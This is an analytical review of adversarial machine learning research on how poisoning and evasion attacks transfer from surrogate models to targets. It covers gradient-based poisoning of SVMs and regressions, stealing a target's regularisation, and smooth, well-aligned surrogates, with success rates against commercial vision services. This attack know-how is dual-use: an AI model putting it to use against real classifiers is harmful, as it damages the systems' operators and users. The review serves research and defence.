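- ∇²_w ℒ, the Hessian, is the curvature of the training objective. High curvature in some direction means that the data and the penalty hold the weights firmly there. The formula uses its inverse, so firmly held weights count for less.
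- ∇ₓ∇_w ℒ is the change in the pull of the poisoned point on each weight when one of its features changes.

The attacker moves x_c a step along this gradient, retrains the surrogate, recomputes the gradient and continues until the clean loss stops rising. With several poisoned points, the attacker cycles through them and adjusts one at a time.

The method needs a training objective with a single, well-defined minimum that the learner reaches. Linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and RBF SVMs come close enough to meeting this requirement, but neural networks do not. The Hessian is also a problem for large models, because a model with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. A network with 42,000 weights has a Hessian with about 1.8 billion entries.

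*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* presents a method that avoids both problems. The learner runs a fixed number of gradient descent steps, between 60 and 200 in the experiments, and need not reach the minimum. The attacker then runs those steps backwards, recomputing each earlier set of weights instead of storing it, and accumulates the effect of the poisoned point. Demontis and colleagues regarded efficient availability poisoning of neural networks as an open problem. They did not build on this method for their surrogates and used only the four algorithms above, whose gradients they could write out. Their gradient formula for logistic regression was new, because the earlier attack on that algorithm did not maximise the validation loss directly.

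### A ridge regression by hand

The smallest useful case is a model with one weight, y = w·x, fit by least squares with a penalty λw². Training gives w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ), where the sums run over the training points.

Suppose the clean points are (1, 1) and (2, 2). The sum of x·y is 5 and the sum of x² is 5, so the slope is 5/5 = 1 without a penalty and 5/15 = 0.33 with a penalty of 10. The attacker adds the point (1, −1), which changes the sums to 4 and 6. The slope falls to 4/6 = 0.67 without the penalty and to 4/16 = 0.25 with it.

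To calculate the gradient, let the attacker's clean loss be half the sum of squared errors on the two clean points. At the unpenalised slope of 0.67, the three factors are:

- The clean loss changes with the slope at a rate of 5·(0.67 − 1) = −1.67.
- The Hessian is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.
- The mixed derivative is 2·w·x_c − y_c = 1.33 + 1 = 2.33.

The gradient is −2.33 · (1/6) · (−1.67) = 0.65, so moving the poisoned point to the right raises the clean loss. With the penalty, the gradient is −1.5 · (1/16) · (−3.75) = 0.35.

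| | No penalty | Penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, clean points only | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Slope after adding (1, −1) | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Slope after moving the poison to (2, −1) | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Clean loss, clean points only | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Clean loss after adding (1, −1) | 0.28 | 1.41 |
| Clean loss after moving the poison to (2, −1) | 1.11 | 1.77 |

The penalty adds 10 to the Hessian, so the first poisoned point lowers the penalised slope by only 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the unpenalised slope.

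Adding (1, −1) raises the clean loss by 0.28 without the penalty and by 0.30 with it. The penalised model starts further from the correct slope, where squared error grows faster, so a smaller shift raises the loss by about as much. The penalty helps once the attacker optimises the point. With the poison at (2, −1), the total increase is 1.11 without the penalty and 0.66 with it. The unpenalised target is therefore more vulnerable to an attacker who follows the gradient, though it also fits the clean points far better before the attack.

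None of this shows that a surrogate should match its target. With one feature, the gradient can only point left or right, and it points right for both models, so an attacker whose surrogate had the wrong penalty would still move the poison in the correct direction.

### Why a mismatched penalty can mislead the attacker

With two or more features, the penalty can change the direction of the gradient as well as its length. For example, in a ridge regression with two uncorrelated features whose squares sum to 9 and 1 over the training set, the Hessian is diagonal, with entries 9 + λ for the first weight and 1 + λ for the second.

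Suppose the clean loss is equally sensitive to both weights. Without a penalty, the inverse Hessian scales the first weight by 1/9 and the second by 1, so the attacker should focus mostly on the second weight, which the data constrain only weakly. With λ = 100, the factors are 1/109 and 1/101, so the attacker should put about equal effort into both. The cosine between these two directions is 0.80. A surrogate with λ = 1, much closer to the unpenalised target, gives a cosine of 0.996. This calculation keeps the other two factors of the gradient the same across penalties, although in practice they also depend on the penalty.

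Demontis and colleagues reach the same quantity by repeating their evasion analysis with the target's clean loss in place of its loss at one input. The same three metrics apply: the target's gradient size S, the gradient alignment R and the surrogate's loss variance V.

This analysis implies only that attacks transfer better from a better-aligned surrogate, which does not favour matching over simplicity. A strong regularisation penalty helps by making the surrogate depend less on its particular training sample, but it may hurt by moving the surrogate's gradient away from that of a weakly regularised target. In the digit evasion experiments, the benefit was larger than the harm.

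According to Demontis and colleagues, alignment matters more in poisoning than in evasion because the poisoning attacker's objective is already stable for most classifiers. The attacker maximises a sum of losses over many clean inputs, not the loss at one input, and the sum probably averages out much of the variation from sample to sample. Extra regularisation then has little instability left to remove.

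The measured variances are not enough to tell whether this is true. In the digit poisoning experiment, V was roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001, far lower than in evasion. But V depends on the scale of the loss function, and the two attacks use different loss functions.

### The poisoning experiments

The first poisoning experiment used the same task as the evasion study, telling handwritten 8s from 9s, but with much less data. Each model trained on 500 images. The attacker used 1,000 validation images to compute the poison, and Demontis and colleagues measured the error on another 1,000. They added up to 125 poisoned images, or 20% of the enlarged training set, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

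The surrogates were linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and RBF SVMs, each at a complex and a simple setting. Unlike in the evasion experiment, the simple logistic regression used C = 0.01 instead of 1, and the ridge classifiers used penalties of 10 and 100 instead of 1 and 10. The "complex" ridge classifier here had the same penalty as the "simple" one in the evasion experiment, although the same penalty may have a different effect with 500 images than with 5,900. The labels "complex" and "simple" only rank two settings of one algorithm within one experiment.

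Thirteen models served as targets. Eight used the same algorithms and settings as the surrogates. The other five were two random forests of 100 trees, two neural networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a convolutional neural network.

The second experiment used internet photographs of famous people from the Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) collection. Demontis and colleagues kept the six people with the most images and trained classifiers to separate the person with the most (530 images) from the other five (758 in total). The training, validation and test sets had 300 images each. The team changed a few settings, such as C = 0.1 for the simple logistic regression and a penalty of 1 for the complex ridge classifier.

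#### Complex targets are easier to poison

As in evasion, white-box attacks were usually less effective against the simpler target. With 5% poison, the error on digits rose to 30% for the complex linear SVM and 6% for the simple one. The corresponding errors were 21% and 5% for the RBF SVMs, 24% and 9% for the logistic regressions, and 15% and 12% for the ridge classifiers, which differed least. Without poison, the error was between 3% and 5% for every classifier.

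One reason for this is that the SVM gradient is proportional to the multiplier that training assigns to the poisoned point, and the parameter C caps that multiplier. Strong regularisation means a small C, so a single point cannot have much influence. Demontis and colleagues give defenders the same advice for poisoning as for evasion.

#### Matched and mismatched surrogates

The next table compares matched and mismatched surrogates within each algorithm. Each cell gives the target's error after the attack, first with a surrogate that had the target's setting and then with one that had the algorithm's other setting.

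| Target | Digits, 5% poison | Digits, 20% poison | Faces, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, complex | 30% / 6% | 29% / 10% | 47% / 23% |
| Linear SVM, simple | 6% / 4% | 9% / 6% | 30% / 19% |
| Logistic regression, complex | 25% / 14% | 32% / 37% | 43% / 45% |
| Logistic regression, simple | 9% / 6% | 26% / 8% | 42% / 35% |
| Ridge classifier, complex | 16% / 16% | 30% / 34% | 45% / 44% |
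| Ridge classifier, simple | 12% / 11% | 30% / 25% | 38% / 33% |
| RBF SVM, complex | 19% / 4% | 42% / 10% | 44% / 25% |
| RBF SVM, simple | 5% / 3% | 13% / 4% | 29% / 18% |

On digits with 5% poison, matching the target's complexity did better for seven of the eight targets and tied for the other. With 20% poison it did better for six of the eight, and on faces for seven. The gains were largest for complex SVMs. On digits, a simple RBF surrogate raised the complex RBF SVM's error to only 10%, while a matched one raised it to 42%. Some other gains were slight, particularly at 5% poison, where several attacks on simple targets barely changed the error.

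Demontis and colleagues also found that poisoned images built on complex classifiers showed only minimal changes, while those built on simple classifiers showed large, visible ones. They attribute the small changes to nearby local maxima in the complex surrogates' objectives, where the attack's search stops early.

### Exceptions to the rule

#### Simple logistic and ridge surrogates

The table compares only surrogates that use the target's own algorithm. Matching does worse when surrogates can use other algorithms. With 20% poison on digits, a simple logistic or simple ridge surrogate produced the highest error on all six linear targets, both complex and simple. The complex linear SVM reached 41% error with the simple ridge surrogate and 40% with the simple logistic one, but 29% with the matched SVM. The simple linear SVM reached 26% with the simple logistic surrogate and 9% with the matched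 SVM.

Demontis and colleagues note this exception to their rule. It is a large exception because six of the eight targets that share an algorithm with the surrogates are linear models. It also depends on the amount of poison. With 5% poisoning on digits, the matched surrogate was best for both the complex linear SVM and the complex logistic regression.

Simple logistic regression is a good first choice of surrogate for an attacker who knows nothing about the target. At 20% poisoning, it produced an average error across the thirteen targets of 17% on digits, the same as the simple ridge classifier, and 38% on faces, higher than any other surrogate. But the poisoned digits it generated were ineffective against the neural networks and the RBF SVMs, whose errors stayed between 3% and 5%. A complex linear SVM surrogate raised the neural networks' errors to between 10% and 12%.

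None of the poisoned digits had much effect on random forests, whose error was 5% to 6%. Demontis and colleagues suggest that high-capacity targets can fit outlying poisoned images without changing how they classify the rest. On faces, where the targets had less data and higher error before poisoning, the neural networks' error rose from 16–17% to as much as 34%.

#### Loss variance helped SVM surrogates

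In evasion, surrogates with higher loss variance transferred worse. In the digit poisoning experiment, the opposite was true for SVMs. With 20% poison, the complex linear SVM surrogate caused an average error of 11% across all targets, while the simple one caused 6%. For RBF SVMs, the averages were 13% and 10%.

Instability is unlikely to be useful in itself. A likelier cause is that C caps the poisoned point's influence. At C = 0.01, the poisoning gradient of a linear SVM may be so small that the search ends soon after it begins. The white-box results are consistent with this. The attack computed directly on the simple linear SVM raised its error to only 9%, while the simple logistic surrogate's points raised it to 26%.

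#### Surrogates that beat the white-box attack

In poisoning, several surrogates outdid the white-box attack, which the evasion bound rules out for evasion. This happened against the simple linear SVM and against the complex linear SVM on faces with 5% poison, where the white-box attack gave 27% error and a complex ridge surrogate gave 44%. Demontis and colleagues explain that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better local maximum of the target's loss than a search on the target itself.

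This limits the matching rule. A surrogate identical to the target is the closest possible match, and attacking it is a white-box attack. If another model gives better results, the quality of the search must matter as well as the similarity of the two models. Smoothness, which the paper treats as secondary in poisoning, still appears to matter.

#### Alignment is a weak predictor

Alignment only weakly predicted the ratio between black-box and white-box error, which it should predict well if it decides which surrogate works best. At 10% poison, the Pearson correlation between R and this ratio was 0.31 on both digits and faces, compared with 0.91 for evasion on digits. The p-value of 0.01 makes a chance result unlikely, but a correlation of 0.31 means that alignment accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratio.

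Part of the reason may be that the linear approximation describes only the gain from moving a poisoned point, and a mislabelled point does damage before it moves, as (1, −1) did in the ridge example. The changes to the images can also be large, and the gradient at the starting image is a less accurate guide to the loss far from that image.

### What the significance tests compare

Demontis and colleagues ran the same kind of two-sided binomial test for poisoning as for evasion. For each algorithm, they counted in how many of the ten repetitions the complex surrogate transferred better than the simple one, on average over all targets. Ten wins in ten again give a p-value of about 0.002, while eight give 0.11 and six give 0.75. Because the results are averaged over targets, this doesn't test whether a surrogate transfers better when its complexity matches the target's.

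On digits with 20% poison, all four algorithms had p-values below 0.01, so for each algorithm the better surrogate must have won every time. But a two-sided p-value does not show which surrogate was better, because ten straight wins and ten straight losses both give 0.002. The average errors show that complex surrogates were better for linear and RBF SVMs, and simple ones for logistic regression and ridge, so the four p-values do not all support the same rule.

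On faces, the p-values were 0.75 for both linear SVMs and ridge classifiers, 0.21 for logistic regression and 0.11 for RBF SVMs, none of which is significant. The 0.21 must be a misprint or come from a different calculation, since no number of wins in ten gives that value. Demontis and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference to the small training sets.

The matching rule could also explain the result on faces. If complex surrogates work better against complex targets and simple surrogates against simple ones, their averages over a balanced set of targets should be about even. The linear SVMs on faces fit this pattern. The complex surrogate did far better against the complex target (47% to 23%) and the simple surrogate far better against the simple one (30% to 19%), but their averages over all thirteen targets were 25% and 26%. The result on faces is therefore not evidence against matching.

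It does not confirm matching either. A suitable test would count, for each target, how often the matched surrogate beat the mismatched one over the ten repetitions. Demontis and colleagues report no such test, and their published averages are not enough to run one. The support for matching comes from the pattern in those averages.

The tests of the white-box results are easier to interpret because they address only whether the complex target was more vulnerable. At 5% poison, the difference was significant for all four algorithms on digits and for three on faces. The exception was logistic regression, where the p-value of 0.10 is consistent with the complex target being more vulnerable in eight of ten comparisons.

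### Earlier measurements of transfer

Two earlier studies, which share several authors with Demontis et al., measured how well poisoned points transfer. Neither varied the surrogate's regularisation to see which setting worked best.

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested how well poisoning attacks transfer between learning algorithms. They used two datasets, one of spam and legitimate emails and one of ransomware and harmless programs, with 100 training examples from each and up to 20 poisoned ones. The three learners were logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier trained on squared error) and a small neural network with ten hidden units. The attacker knew the target's training data but not its algorithm, so the experiment isolates the effect of choosing the wrong kind of surrogate.

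Poisoned points transferred between the two linear classifiers with almost no loss of effect. Points built on a linear classifier did less, but still noticeable, damage to the neural network. Points built on the neural network had a much weaker effect on the linear classifiers. This is roughly what a matching rule would predict, with linear surrogates suiting linear targets. But a network with ten hidden units differs from a linear classifier in more than capacity. Its training objective is also harder to optimise against, so the weak transfer could also come from a poorer attack.

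Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, looked at the opposite situation, in which the attacker knew the learning algorithm but had to use a substitute training set. They poisoned linear regression models that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They measured damage by the mean squared error on test data and reported the ratio between the error from the transferred attack and the error from an attack that used the target's own training set. A ratio of 1 means that both attacks did equal damage.

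| Data | Attack | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin doses | Optimised | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| | Statistical | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | Optimised | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| | Statistical | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| House prices | Optimised | 1.78 | 0.48 |
| | Statistical | 1.03 | 0.89 |

LASSO is a regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The optimised attack follows the gradient through the retrained model and often adjusts both the features and the response value of the poisoned point. The statistical attack, which is much faster, draws points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounds their features to the ends of the allowed range, and sets each response to whichever extreme does more harm.

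Nine of the twelve ratios lie between 0.89 and 1.11, so substitute data usually worked about as well as the target's own training data. The two largest exceptions were both from the optimised attack on house prices. Compared with poison made using the target's own data, the transferred poison did 78% more damage with LASSO and less than half as much with ridge. Jagielski and colleagues leave these results for future work. The house price dataset had by far the most features, 275, and fewer than 500 training records, so the trained weights probably depended more on the particular sample. The attack using the target's own data may also have stopped at a poor local maximum, which would explain how a transferred attack could do more damage.

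Because the surrogate always used the target's learning algorithm, the study cannot show how much a different algorithm would have weakened the attack. The results do suggest that an attacker who knows the algorithm can usually succeed with different training data.

### Estimating the target's regularisation

To follow the matching rule, an attacker has to know how strongly the target is regularised. Demontis and colleagues recommend estimating this first, then training a surrogate with a similar level of regularisation. For the estimate, they cite *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018), which presents attacks that recover the settings a learner chose before training. The attacks cover ridge regression, logistic regression, SVMs and neural networks, and Wang and Gong report accurate results, including in an evaluation on Amazon's machine-learning service.

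The condition behind the poisoning gradient shows why this is possible in principle. At the trained weights, the pull of the training data and the pull of the penalty balance exactly, so someone who knows the weights and the data can solve for the penalty strength. In the ridge example, suppose an observer knows the clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and the trained slope of 1/3. The data pull the slope up by 5 − 5·(1/3) = 10/3, and the penalty pulls it down by λ·(1/3), so λ must be 10.

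A model with many weights gives one such equation for each weight, all with the same unknown λ, so errors in individual equations tend to average out. The attacker can also use substitute data, though the estimate of λ will be less accurate. If the observer had collected (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8) instead of the true points, the same calculation would give λ = 9.4, close enough to choose a surrogate.

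The weights are harder to obtain. The 2020 survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* describes an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that recovers them by sending inputs to the target and solving equations from the confidence values it returns. This attack fails if the target returns only a class label. It also needs query access, which the black-box attacker of Demontis and colleagues does not have. Following their advice on poisoning therefore requires more knowledge than their threat model allows, whereas a strongly regularised surrogate for evasion needs no information about the target's settings.

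An attacker who has recovered the weights has less need to match the target's complexity, because they already hold a copy of the trained model. If they also know the regularisation penalty and have some similar data, they can imitate its training closely. Matching is most useful to an attacker with intermediate knowledge, who knows the algorithm and can guess roughly how strongly the target is regularised, for instance because the operator uses a library's default settings.

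## The case for smooth, well-aligned surrogates over simple ones

On the rival account of evasion, attacks made on a simple surrogate transfer well only when its simplicity makes it smoother or better aligned with the target. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for this account. They trained deep networks in a dozen ways and found that some kinds of regularisation greatly improve transfer, while others make it worse than ordinary training does.

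### Why alignment is not enough

The theory began as work on defence. A defender can combine several networks into an ensemble, but this helps little if an attack on one network transfers to the others. *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that training the networks to have input gradients at right angles, and so zero alignment, is not enough to prevent transfer. Two classifiers can have almost the same decision boundary even if their gradients are at right angles nearly everywhere, provided the gradients change direction quickly.

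Smoothness determines how far from the starting image a gradient still predicts the loss well. Yang and colleagues call a model β-smooth if its input gradients at any two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between the inputs. A linear model has β = 0. They proved that smooth models rarely share adversarial examples when their gradients are at right angles to each other. Smoothness can reduce or increase transfer, because it makes alignment at the starting image a better predictor of what happens at the perturbed one. An attacker wants a smooth surrogate that is well aligned with the target, while the defender of an ensemble wants smooth networks that are badly aligned with each other.

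The constant β depends on the worst pair of inputs anywhere, so it is hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues instead measure smoothness locally, by calculating the curvature of the loss at each image in its most curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input) and averaging over the images. A lower average means a smoother model.

### The lower bound on transfer

Yang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer. They count a transfer as successful only if the surrogate F and the target G both classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. Their main theorem covers attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. Zhang and colleagues restate the bound for attacks that accept any wrong label, using their own local measure of curvature.

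The proof tracks how far the perturbation δ moves along each model's gradient direction. Let σ be the largest curvature of a model's loss on the data. Over a change of length ε, the loss can differ from its linear estimate by at most σε²/2. If the attack fools the surrogate, the loss for the true label must have risen above the loss for some wrong label. The perturbation must then have moved at least this far along the surrogate's gradient:

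c_F = the smallest value, over all inputs, of [ℓ_wrong(x′) − ℓ_true(x) − σ_F ε²/2] / ‖ĝ‖

Here ℓ_wrong(x′) is the lowest loss for any wrong label at the perturbed image, ℓ_true(x) is the loss for the true label at the original, and ‖ĝ‖ is the length of the surrogate's gradient. The target is certain to make an error if the perturbation moves far enough along its own gradient:

c_G = the largest value, over all inputs, of [ℓ_wrong(x′) − ℓ_true(x) + σ_G ε²/2] / ‖g‖

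Alignment links the two models. Two directions with cosine R differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2R), so the movement along the target's gradient can fall short of the movement along the surrogate's by at most ε√(2 − 2R). Markov's inequality then limits how often the movement along the target's gradient can fall below c_G, given its average and the fact that it never exceeds ε. The result is:

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_G)] · √(2 − 2R_min)

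The terms have the following roles:

- 1 − α is the probability that the attack fools the surrogate. An attack that fails on the surrogate cannot count as a transfer.
- γ_F and γ_G are the error rates of the two models on unperturbed images. An inaccurate surrogate lowers the bound.
- c_F carries the surrogate's smoothness. Lower curvature raises c_F, and a higher c_F raises the bound. On a curved surrogate, an attack can succeed by finding a local bend in the loss that the target lacks. On a smooth one, it has to move along the gradient.
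- c_G carries the target's curvature and gradient length, which the attacker cannot change.
- R_min is the lowest gradient alignment on any input.

Suppose ε is 1, c_G is 0.2, the attack always fools the surrogate, and neither model makes errors on clean images. If c_F and the alignment R_min are both 0.9, at least 32% of attacks transfer. Lowering c_F to 0.7, as a rougher surrogate might, reduces this guarantee to 7%. Keeping c_F at 0.9 and lowering R_min to 0.8 reduces it to 8%.

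The bound guarantees nothing for real networks. Even with a perfect surrogate attack, no errors on clean inputs, c_F = ε and c_G = 0, it reduces to 1 − √(2 − 2R_min), which is positive only if the alignment exceeds 0.5 on every input. Zhang and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.141 between ResNet18 and VGG16, two standard networks. They use the bound to choose which surrogate properties to study, and their evidence that these properties matter comes from experiments.

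The bound also suggests a weakness in their curvature-based measure of smoothness. Halving a surrogate's loss everywhere halves both its curvature and its gradient, so c_F stays the same. Training methods that shrink the gradient can therefore make a surrogate look smoother on this measure without improving the bound as much.

### Why a little adversarial training helps

The paper's title refers to a pattern that Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon reported in 2021. Attacks transfer better from surrogates adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget than from standard ones, and worse from surrogates trained with a large budget. Zhang and colleagues reproduced this pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the much larger ImageNet photograph collection. They trained ResNet18 surrogates for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 surrogates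 for ImageNette, each from three random seeds, and attacked networks of other designs. The training budgets ranged from 0.01 to 1 in Euclidean length on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255.

They explain the pattern by splitting the adversarial training loss into the ordinary loss and the largest increase that a perturbation within the budget can cause. If an image is at a minimum of the loss, the linear part of that increase is zero and the rest is approximately σε²/2, where ε is now the training budget. Adversarial training therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the budget.

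Consistent with this, curvature fell steeply as the training budget rose from zero, then levelled off because the models were already very smooth. Alignment with the targets fell gradually over the whole range. A small budget therefore makes the surrogate much smoother with little loss of alignment, and raising it further mostly reduces alignment. The best training budget varied with the dataset and the attack budget, so an attacker cannot rely on a single value.

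Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks made with the ImageNette surrogates on three commercial image-recognition services. The table gives the percentage of attacks that caused an error, first with a budget of 8/255 and then with 16/255.

| Surrogate | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 / 13.4 | 30.0 / 53.8 | 18.6 / 52.2 |
| Adversarially trained, budget 1 | 9.6 / 24.0 | 38.2 / 60.4 | 35.0 / 82.6 |
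| Adversarially trained, budget 5 | 7.8 / 16.0 | 22.2 / 53.4 | 15.6 / 60.0 |

The surrogate with the larger training budget did worse than the standard one on all three services at 8/255. At 16/255 it did slightly better than the standard one on two of them, but still worse than the surrogate with the smaller budget. Smoothness seems to help more when the perturbation is larger.

### Why adversarial training reduces alignment

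The loss of alignment is harder to explain. Natural images fill only a thin region, or manifold, of the space of possible pixel combinations, and many perturbed images lie outside it. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a larger training budget brings more off-manifold images into the training data, so the surrogate learns from a different distribution than the target does and its gradients point in different directions.

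Four common ways of altering training data all reduced alignment to some degree on CIFAR-10. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion, Cutout masks a random region, and label smoothing moves some of the true label's probability to the wrong ones. Alignment between ResNet18 and a standard VGG16 fell from 0.141 to about 0.035 with Mixup or CutMix and to 0.047 with label smoothing. Cutout reduced alignment the least, and on ImageNette it left alignment about the same as standard training.

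This supports the claim that a shift in the training data can damage alignment. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training, which changes only the images. The three methods that did the most damage all change the labels, and Cutout, which keeps them as adversarial training does, did little damage.

Another result fits the conjecture better. If changing the training data changes the direction of a model's gradients, two models trained on similarly changed data should align with each other. A lightly adversarially trained surrogate did align better with an adversarially trained VGG16 (0.178) than a standard surrogate did (0.131).

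### Regularising the gradients

An attacker who wants smoothness without changing the training data can penalise gradients instead. Zhang and colleagues tested four penalties. Two act on the input gradient, which is closely related to the curvature they want to reduce:

- Input-gradient regularisation adds the length of the loss's input gradient to the training loss, multiplied by a constant.
- Jacobian regularisation adds the size of the matrix of derivatives of the network's raw outputs with respect to the input. When this matrix is close to zero, so is the input gradient of the loss.

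The others act on the weights, in the hope that flatness there carries over to the inputs:

- Explicit gradient regularisation adds the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the weights.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

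All four methods generally made the surrogates smoother, and the input penalties did so most. SAM's advantage was that its surrogates aligned better than standard ones with networks trained by every other method. Cross-architecture alignment with a standard VGG16 was 0.196 for SAM, 0.185 for Jacobian regularisation and 0.139 for input-gradient regularisation. The last figure is almost the same as for a standard surrogate. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined SAM with each input penalty, and SAM with Jacobian regularisation reached 0.219.

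The next table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for attacks against two standard targets.

| Training of the ResNet18 surrogate | ResNet50, attack budget 8/255 | DenseNet121, attack budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9 | 70.7 |
| Mixup, weak | 57.1 | 47.1 |
| Mixup, strong | 31.3 | 22.8 |
| Adversarial training | 87.8 | 65.3 |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 96.0 | 63.7 |
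| Jacobian regularisation | 94.1 | 84.1 |
| Explicit gradient regularisation | 94.2 | 62.8 |
| SAM | 97.5 | 88.5 |
| SAM with input-gradient regularisation | 97.6 | 65.4 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 98.6 | 91.5 |

Against ResNet50, every gradient penalty raised the success rate by 14 points or more. Against DenseNet121 at half the budget, input-gradient regularisation lowered the success rate by seven points, even though the surrogate was much smoother. This drop disappeared at larger budgets, and at 8/255 the regularised surrogate succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the standard one.

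Misalignment probably caused the loss at 4/255, but the published alignment figures for this surrogate cover only VGG16. On VGG16, input-gradient regularisation barely changed the alignment and raised the success rate at 4/255 from 42.3% to 55.6%. The account predicts such a rise when smoothness improves and alignment stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither greater smoothness nor lower complexity guarantees better transfer. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat both input-gradient and Jacobian regularisation in 11 of 12 combinations of target and budget, although both penalties produced smoother surrogates. On ImageNette, SAM lost to input-gradient regularisation in 11 of 12 combinations and to Jacobian regularisation in all 12. Combining SAM with Jacobian regularisation worked well on both datasets, with 93.6% success against DenseNet121 on ImageNette at a budget of 8/255, compared with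 42.7% for standard training.

The reason SAM improves alignment is uncertain. Other researchers have shown that SAM approximates Bayesian learning, in which a model represents a whole distribution of plausible weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacking a SAM surrogate is therefore a little like attacking an ensemble, but they call this explanation speculative.

SAM also helped with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and usually make poor surrogates. Attacks crafted on one ordinary transformer fooled DenseNet121 37.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for attacks crafted on a version trained with SAM. SAM may not explain the whole difference, because the ordinary transformer was trained with Mixup and other strong augmentation and the SAM version was not.

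### How well the two properties predict transfer

To test whether smoothness and alignment account for transfer together, Zhang and colleagues pooled their surrogates and calculated how strongly each property correlated with the success rate. These are the Pearson coefficients for CIFAR-10 with ResNet50 as the target:

| Property of the surrogate | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment with the target | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
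| Smoothness | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| How often the attack fools the surrogate | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Alignment mattered more at small attack budgets and smoothness more at large ones, and the other three CIFAR-10 targets showed the same trend. This makes sense geometrically, because the gradient changes little over a short distance. Its initial direction therefore determines the outcome. Over a longer distance, a rough loss soon makes that direction useless.

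A linear regression on smoothness and alignment explained 77% to 92% of the variation in transfer success on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. Adding accuracy and the rate at which attacks fooled the surrogate usually raised this by only a few percentage points.

The regression somewhat overstates how well smoothness and alignment explain transfer. Zhang and colleagues fitted and evaluated it on the same surrogates and did not report predictions for new ones. The pool included heavily augmented surrogates with poor alignment and poor transfer, which strengthens the correlation. The experiments also used only reasonably accurate surrogates and left out, for example, undertrained ones, so they provide little evidence about the effect of accuracy.

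Choosing the better-aligned surrogate can also reduce transfer. A Mixup surrogate's alignment with a Mixup-trained VGG16 was 0.160, about four times that of a standard surrogate. But the Mixup surrogate fooled that kind of target in 54% of attacks, compared with 69% for the standard one. Mixup tended to make the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, which may explain the reversal.

### Robust surrogates against robust targets

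Most of these results concern standard targets. When the target has special training, an attacker might do better to copy that training, as in poisoning. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ResNet18 surrogates and VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of attacks that caused an error.

| Target's training | Standard surrogate | Surrogate trained like the target | SAM with Jacobian regularisation |
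|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 51 | 77 | 89 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 22 | 70 | 47 |
| Cutout | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Mixup | 69 | 54 | 94 |
| CutMix | 79 | 55 | 98 |
| Label smoothing | 72 | 47 | 97 |

Training the surrogate the same way as the target helped substantially only when the target was adversarially trained. Against the more robust target, a surrogate matched in this way was three times as effective as a standard one and also beat one trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation. Zhang and colleagues report that one of their two combinations was always the best choice, so against this target it must have been the other combination, SAM with input-gradient regularisation.

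Two later studies examined robust surrogates on a larger scale and appear to disagree. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that how robust a defended surrogate is has little to do with how well its attacks transfer. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained models make better surrogates than standard ones. The designs differ in several ways:

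| | Fenaux and colleagues | Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Robust surrogates | Published defended models, three per collection and ten more on CIFAR-10 | Four small architectures, each also trained normally |
| Strength of defence | Models from a benchmark that tests at 8/255 (CIFAR-10) and 4/255 (ImageNet) | Adversarial training at 2/255 |
| Attack budget | 8/255 and 4/255 | 16/255 |
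| Attacks | Nine | One |
| Targets | 78 models on CIFAR-10 and 85 on ImageNet, some defended | Eight larger architectures, each trained both ways |

#### Robustness among defended surrogates

Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong white-box attack, divided the ranking into ten groups, and randomly picked one model from each to use as a surrogate against other defended models. For the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and attack success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness is not a significant factor.

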